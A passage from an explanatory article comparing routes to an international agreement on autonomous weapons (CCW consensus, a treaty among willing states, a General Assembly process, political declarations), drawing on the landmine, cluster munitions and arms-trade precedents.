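|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Consensus | Armies that use the weapons help to write the rules | No protocol at all, if they also block it |
| Treaty among willing states | Participants set the rules, and can vote | Speed and stronger prohibitions | Most of the weapons remain unrestricted |
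| General Assembly process | Majority vote | Every UN member can take part | The same, with more political pressure on them |
| Political declaration | Each government signs up | Quick, and easy to update | Even less influence, since it binds nobody |

#### Consensus in the CCW

A major advantage of the CCW is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties, so a rule they accepted would apply to many of the weapons that matter. The other parties may have to settle for a text that changes little to get these states' agreement, as they did with the elements in September.

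Consensus lets a government block a CCW protocol even though it could avoid being bound by not joining. In May 2026, for example, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers, and the rest were not bound by it. Russia could therefore have let other states negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons and then declined to join. It blocked the talks instead, perhaps because it expected such a treaty to make its own weapons look illegitimate.

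Stop Killer Robots says Article 8 of the convention offers a way around the veto. Any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. So far 66 parties, just one more than the 65 required, have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, but some may have meant only negotiations that everyone accepted.

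Article 8 may also only postpone the problem, because it requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could attend the conference and argue that it still has a veto. Supporters of a new protocol could insist on a vote, but this would rely on a disputed reading of the convention, so they might prefer to write a separate treaty.

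#### A treaty among willing states

Governments negotiated a landmine ban outside the CCW after a CCW conference produced only modest limits in May 1996. Canada invited willing states to begin work on the ban that October, and they signed it 14 months later. The cluster munitions treaty took 15 months, from a meeting in Oslo in February 2007 to its adoption in Dublin in May 2008.

Willing states could negotiate a treaty that includes what the GGE left out, such as a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons and on making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. They would not have to weaken each clause until Russia accepted it. But the treaty would not cover Russia's V2U drone or American and Chinese drones, and probably not Israeli or Indian ones either. If Britain, Japan and South Korea also stayed out, few parties would have advanced autonomous weapons, except perhaps France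 and Germany.

A treaty can still affect countries that reject it. The United States never joined the cluster munitions convention, but Textron, the American manufacturer of the CBU-105, stopped making it in 2016 after orders fell and the political climate turned against it. But in 2023 the United States sent Ukraine other cluster munitions from its stockpile because Ukraine was short of shells. Autonomous drones are cheaper and more useful to most armies than cluster bombs, so stigma would probably restrain their users less.

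Allies would also need rules for fighting together. A German unit bound by the treaty might serve under an American commander who uses weapons the treaty prohibits. The cluster munitions convention lets its parties join operations with states outside it, as long as they do not use the munitions themselves or expressly request their use when they control the choice of munitions. A similar clause would make it easier for NATO members to join the treaty, but would also let them benefit from attacks they could not lawfully carry out themselves.

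#### A General Assembly process

The Assembly can start treaty negotiations by vote, so Russia and the United States could not block them. More than 60 UN members that are not parties to the CCW, including Egypt, could take part on equal terms. The Assembly can also consider policing and human rights, which lie outside the CCW's usual scope.

Two earlier treaties that went through the UN General Assembly had different results. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020, so a power that stays out at first may join later. In 2017 states negotiated a ban on nuclear weapons under an Assembly mandate and adopted it by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

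China's record suggests that its response to a treaty on autonomous weapons might follow the first pattern, especially if the prohibitions were narrow. The United States and Russia are more likely to treat it as they treat the nuclear ban. Supporters also cannot assume that all 163 states that voted for the October resolution would back a separate process. The resolution called on the CCW's parties to negotiate, and some governments voted for it because they want the work to stay in the CCW.

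#### Political declarations

A declaration suits governments that accept limits but not a treaty. The United States launched one on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though Russia and China have not. The declaration commits endorsing states to measures such as legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Because a declaration needs no ratification, it can also cover technical details that would take years to negotiate in a treaty.

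A government can abandon a declaration as easily as it can sign one. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final principles, and the United States and China declined. Declarations also tend to attract governments that already intend to follow them, and have the least effect on the conduct of those that do not.

Smaller agreements between rivals may achieve more. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the United States, President Trump and President Xi discussed human control over autonomous weapons during the week of the Geneva conference. The two countries could agree, for example, to keep armed autonomous vessels away from each other's warships. Such an agreement would not be legally binding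 or protect civilians in Ukraine, but it could prevent an accidental clash between the two navies, which a treaty that both countries refuse to join could not do.

States have also regulated landmines through a weaker agreement and a stronger one at the same time. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined the complete ban on anti-personnel mines, but they are still bound by the CCW's 1996 limits on landmines.
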